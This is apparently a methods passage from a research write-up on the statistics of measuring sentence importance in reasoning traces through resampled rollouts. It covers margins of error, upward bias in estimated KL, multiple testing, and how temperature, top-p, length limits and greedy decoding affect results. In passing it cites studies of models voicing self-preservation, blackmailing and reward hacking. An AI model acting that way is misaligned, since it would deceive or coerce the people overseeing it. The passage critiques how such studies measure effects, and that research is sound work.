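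Macar and colleagues allocated rollouts differently in a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and only one rollout from each sentence, which takes as many rollouts as generating 100 per sentence for five traces. They then grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each cluster.

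A single rollout before and after a sentence gives almost no information about that sentence's effect, but an average over 1,000 similar sentences would have a standard error of about two percentage points. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that most increased the chance of a "no". Rollouts with "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had very little effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. This design estimates the effect of a type of sentence, so measuring the effect of one sentence in one trace still requires intensive resampling.

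### Margins of error

If the success rate is p in both conditions and each condition has n independent rollouts, the standard error of the difference in observed success rates is √(2p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. At p = 0.5 and n = 100, the margin is 14 percentage points, so an observed rise from 45% to 55% is compatible with no effect.

A true effect equal to the margin would pass a significance test only about half the time. Detecting an effect 80% of the time requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is how Du and colleagues get 0.28 for 50 rollouts. The table applies these formulas to the average trace at a success rate of 50%.

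| Rollouts per set | 95% margin | Change detected four times in five | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 28 points | 15 million |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points | 30 million |
| 400 | 7 points | 10 points | 120 million |
| 770 | 5 points | 7 points | 230 million |

The margins shrink as the success rate approaches 100%. At a 90% success rate, sets of 100 rollouts give a margin of 8 points. The margins widen when a filter discards rollouts. For example, if a filter keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, and only 10 of 100 do, the margin at a 50% success rate is about 32 points. Pooling neighbouring steps between changepoints, or sharing random draws between similar models, can reduce the number of rollouts needed.

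### Why an estimated outcome KL is too high

An estimated difference in success rates can err in either direction, but an estimated KL divergence can't fall below zero, so noise pushes it upwards. Suppose a sentence has no effect, and the rollouts with and without it have the same probabilities pₖ for K possible answers. Two sets of N rollouts will still produce slightly different shares, aₖ and bₖ. For small differences,

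KL(a‖b) ≈ ½ Σ (aₖ − bₖ)² / pₖ.

Each share has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N, so the squared difference averages 2pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N. Substituting this cancels pₖ in the denominator, and the average estimate becomes

Σ (1 − pₖ)/N = (K − 1)/N.

With 100 rollouts per set, a sentence with no effect scores 0.01 nats on average if there are two possible answers, and 0.05 nats if there are six. For comparison, a real rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% has a true score of only 0.02. Noise matters much less for large effects. When a sentence raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, noise adds about 0.02 to a true score of 0.83.

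If the two sets have different sizes, M and N, the bias is ½(K − 1)(1/M + 1/N). A filter that leaves 10 rollouts in one set and 100 in the other raises the bias to 0.055 nats for two answers and 0.275 nats for six.

The formulas in *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* do not correct for this. Macar and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence and six categories of outcome. If all six were common, sentences with no effect would average 0.05 nats, yet the reported averages for self-preservation are 0.001 to 0.003. Such low values suggest either that nearly all rollouts ended the same way at most of these positions, or that the calculation smoothed or combined the counts. In the first case, the scores are low partly because the outcome was already mostly settled.

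An upward bias can't explain low scores, so the finding on self-preservation still holds. But the bias could exaggerate the difference between self-preservation and plans. Plans are harder to remove, so fewer of their rollouts are likely to qualify for the stricter score. If 20 rollouts qualified for a plan and 80 for a statement about survival, the bias with two outcomes would be 0.03 nats for the plan and 0.011 for the statement, even if neither had any effect.

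A permutation test can check for bias in the measured KL without new rollouts. The researcher mixes the two sets of rollouts, divides them at random into sets of the original sizes and recalculates the KL, repeating this many times. The average of these KL values estimates the bias. With 100 rollouts per set, about 5% of the values should exceed 0.038 nats if there are two common outcomes, or about 0.11 nats if there are six.

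### Answers that appear in only one set

The estimated KL is also infinite if an answer appears at least once without the sentence but never with it. Suppose an answer has a true probability of 1% in both conditions, and each condition has 100 rollouts. The answer has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a given condition and a 37% chance of never appearing. This answer alone therefore makes the estimate infinite 23% of the time, even though the sentence has no effect.

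Researchers usually replace the zero with a small number, and the score can depend heavily on which number they choose. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one appears once in 100 rollouts without the sentence and never in 100 rollouts with it. Replacing the zero probability with one in a billion gives a score of 0.15 nats, while adding half a count to each answer in both sets gives 0.0065. The formulas in *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* don't include a rule for this, so anyone comparing small scores from different studies would have to look for one in the code.

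A signed difference in success rates avoids both problems, at the price of ignoring shifts among wrong answers.

### Many sentences, few prompts

Most traces contain dozens of sentences, so some will look important by chance. Among 144 sentences with no effect, about seven would pass a test at the 5% level. With 100 rollouts per set and a success rate of 50%, the largest apparent change among them would typically be about 20 points. A strict standard correction divides the 5% by 144, which means a change must reach about 25 points to pass.

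Du and colleagues simulated a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged steps. They used 50 rollouts per step and tested whether each change exceeded ten points. Without the correction, the test detected a 20-point jump in about 40% of the traces that had one, but it also flagged at least one step in 14% to 25% of traces with no jump. The correction reduced those false alarms to at most 0.2% of traces, but it also reduced the detection rate for the jump to less than 5%.

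Choosing the steps with the highest scores also exaggerates their effects. In the split-half check by Du and colleagues, the effects of steps chosen by an uncorrected test shrank to between 15% and 59% of the first estimate. A study that reports the most important sentence of a trace should therefore score that sentence on rollouts that were not used to choose it.

More rollouts per sentence don't reduce the variation between prompts. Suppose the effect of a type of sentence has a standard deviation of 20 points across problems. With 10 problems and sets of 100 rollouts, the average effect has a standard error of 6.7 points. Spreading the same number of rollouts over 40 problems, with sets of 25, reduces it to 3.9 points.

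In the test of receiver heads in *Thought Anchors*, the intact model attempted 32 problems 16 times each, or 512 runs, and was correct 64.1% of the time. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin would be about 4 points either way. The published interval, from 56.0% to 72.1%, has a margin about twice that because the problems differ in difficulty. The 512 runs therefore estimate general accuracy about as precisely as 136 independent runs would.

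The choice of problems also affects the result. For their main analysis, Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and kept ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. This is a sensible way to find traces whose outcome can change, but the resulting scores will overstate how often a sentence matters on easier problems. Macar and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments concentrate on specific prompts.

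### Temperature decides which branches appear

An importance score describes a model under particular decoding settings. Zhang and colleagues define the unit of comparison as a model with its decoding settings and stopping rule, including any cap on length.

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose a model writes "so" with 95% probability and "wait" with 5%, so the odds of "wait" are 1 to 19. At temperature 0.6, they fall to about 1 to 135, or 0.7%. In 100 rollouts at temperature 1, the model takes the "wait" branch about five times. At 0.6, almost half of all sets of 100 rollouts don't contain the "wait" branch.

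Top-p can then remove the branch. With a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the model never writes "wait" because "so" alone reaches the required 95%.

When a model chooses between two tokens, top-p sampling removes the less likely one if its probability is too low. *Thought Anchors*, Macar and colleagues, and Du and colleagues all used a top-p of 0.95, but their temperatures were 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. If the program applies temperature before top-p, as is usual, the less likely token needs an original probability of at least about 15%, 11% and 5%, respectively. A token with a probability of 10% would therefore appear in a tenth of Du and colleagues' rollouts and in none of the rollouts in the other two studies.

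This may help explain why Du and colleagues found calculations more important than *Thought Anchors* did. If a model gives a wrong digit a probability of 8%, it makes that error in about 8% of rollouts under Du and colleagues' settings, so a correct calculation removes a real risk. Under the settings in *Thought Anchors*, the error might never happen. Each study used one combination of settings throughout, so neither can test this explanation. Testing it by resampling a few high-scoring sentences at a second temperature would take modest compute.

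Researchers who want rarer alternatives could raise the temperature only for the replacement sentence and then return to normal settings. The score would include alternatives that the model rarely or never writes in ordinary use.

### How top-p makes a small change infinite

Top-p also causes a problem for measures based on probabilities. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "wait" from 6% to 4%, with "so" as the only other option. Without top-p, the KL divergence from the original to the changed model is 0.0045 nats. With a top-p of 0.95, the original model keeps both tokens because "so" reaches only 94%. After the intervention, "so" reaches 96%, so top-p removes "wait" and the KL becomes infinite. By the chain rule, the sequence KL is then also infinite, even if the original model rarely reaches this point.

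The divergence in the other direction is finite, at 0.06 nats. Calculating KL on the full predictions while sampling with top-p also gives a finite number, but that number isn't the divergence between the distributions that produced the texts. Setting top-p to 1 avoids this mismatch, though the rollouts may not resemble the text that users see.

### When a length limit cuts off the return

A model can only return to its original answer after a digression if the token limit leaves it room to finish. Suppose 2,000 tokens remain after a certain sentence, and the model normally needs 1,500. In 40% of rollouts, the sentence triggers a check that adds 1,000 tokens, so those rollouts need 2,500 and are cut off. Every rollout would reach the correct answer if allowed to finish. If the researcher counts unfinished responses as wrong, the measured success rate falls from 100% to 60%, which makes a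 harmless digression look like a serious error.

In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 167% on average. At that rate, a trace that normally takes 8,000 tokens would grow to more than 21,000, so a 16,000-token limit would cut it off and hide the model's ability to recover.

Dropping unfinished responses has the opposite fault, because it removes the responses in which an intervention caused a long digression. *Thought Anchors* reports both treatments for its test of receiver heads, which limited responses to 16,384 tokens. Omitting unfinished responses instead of counting them as wrong raised accuracy by less than two points, to 29% with 512 receiver heads disabled and 39% with other heads disabled. The difference was small presumably because few responses reached the limit. Reporting unfinished responses as a separate outcome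 would show readers how many did.

### Greedy decoding doesn't replace rollouts

Comparing one greedily decoded text with the intervention to one without it avoids repeated sampling, but rounding errors make the comparison unreliable for long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues found a nine-point standard deviation for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 when they changed the hardware or batch size. The share of heads in 30 independent coin flips has about the same standard deviation, √(0.25/30), so these changes were about as disruptive as drawing a new random answer to every problem.

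The number format makes a large difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation for this model on AIME was zero, and only 2.2% of its answers to the 500 easier problems diverged, compared with over 90% in the common 16-bit format. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than a full 32-bit model.

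The size of a batch doesn't predict whether a text will change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. In a batch of eight copies, the text differed from token 58 onwards from the text produced by running the prompt alone, but in batches of 32 and 128 it was the same. A test of one prompt can't show how often this happens. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work in which accuracy on the same test suite changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

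Judge models also rely on greedy decoding being reproducible, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). When it isn't, a judge at temperature 0 could label the same response differently on another day, which would add noise to the measured rate of a behaviour.

Rounding matters less for averages over many sampled rollouts. Yuan and colleagues sampled the same reasoning model at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Across six set-ups, its average accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute this variation largely to limited numerical precision. But random sampling alone could produce standard deviations of up to 2.3 and 1.1 points, so rounding may have added nothing to the usual margin of error. They recommend sampling several times and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for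 a single greedy run. Running both conditions on the same hardware is also sensible, because it keeps any systematic difference between machines from being mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table describes a digression that returns to the same outcome before any length limit.

| Case | Signal | Rollouts | Settings | Effect of a digression |
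|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference weights (Turner, Wu and Batson) | Next-token KL and loss | None | Existing text | Not measured |
| Film reviews (Amini and colleagues) | Sequence KL | 4,000 per prompt | 50 tokens in the repetition by Re and colleagues | Adds the divergence at the fork, whatever the length |
| Token swaps (*Sparse but Critical*) | Accuracy | 32 per problem | Temperature 1, top-p 0.7, up to 8,000 tokens | None |
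| Mathematical traces (*Thought Anchors*) | Outcome KL | 100 per sentence | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | None |
| Blackmail (Macar and colleagues) | Outcome KL and resilience | 100 per sentence, plus repeated removals | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | None on KL; raises resilience if the removed idea returns |
| Consequential steps (Du and colleagues) | Advantage | 50 per step | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | None, unless it puts the answer at risk |
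| Reward hacking (Meek and colleagues) | Share of runs that hack | 60 per steering setting | Steering strengths from 2 to 28 | None if the run ends honestly |
| Stored responses (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) | Log probability of two fixed texts | None for ranking heads | Greedy decoding, about 128 tokens | Cancels out if neither text contains it |
| Coupled comparison (Zhang and colleagues) | Difference in judge scores | 8 per prompt | Temperature 1, up to 768 tokens | Depends on the judge; the texts no longer match |
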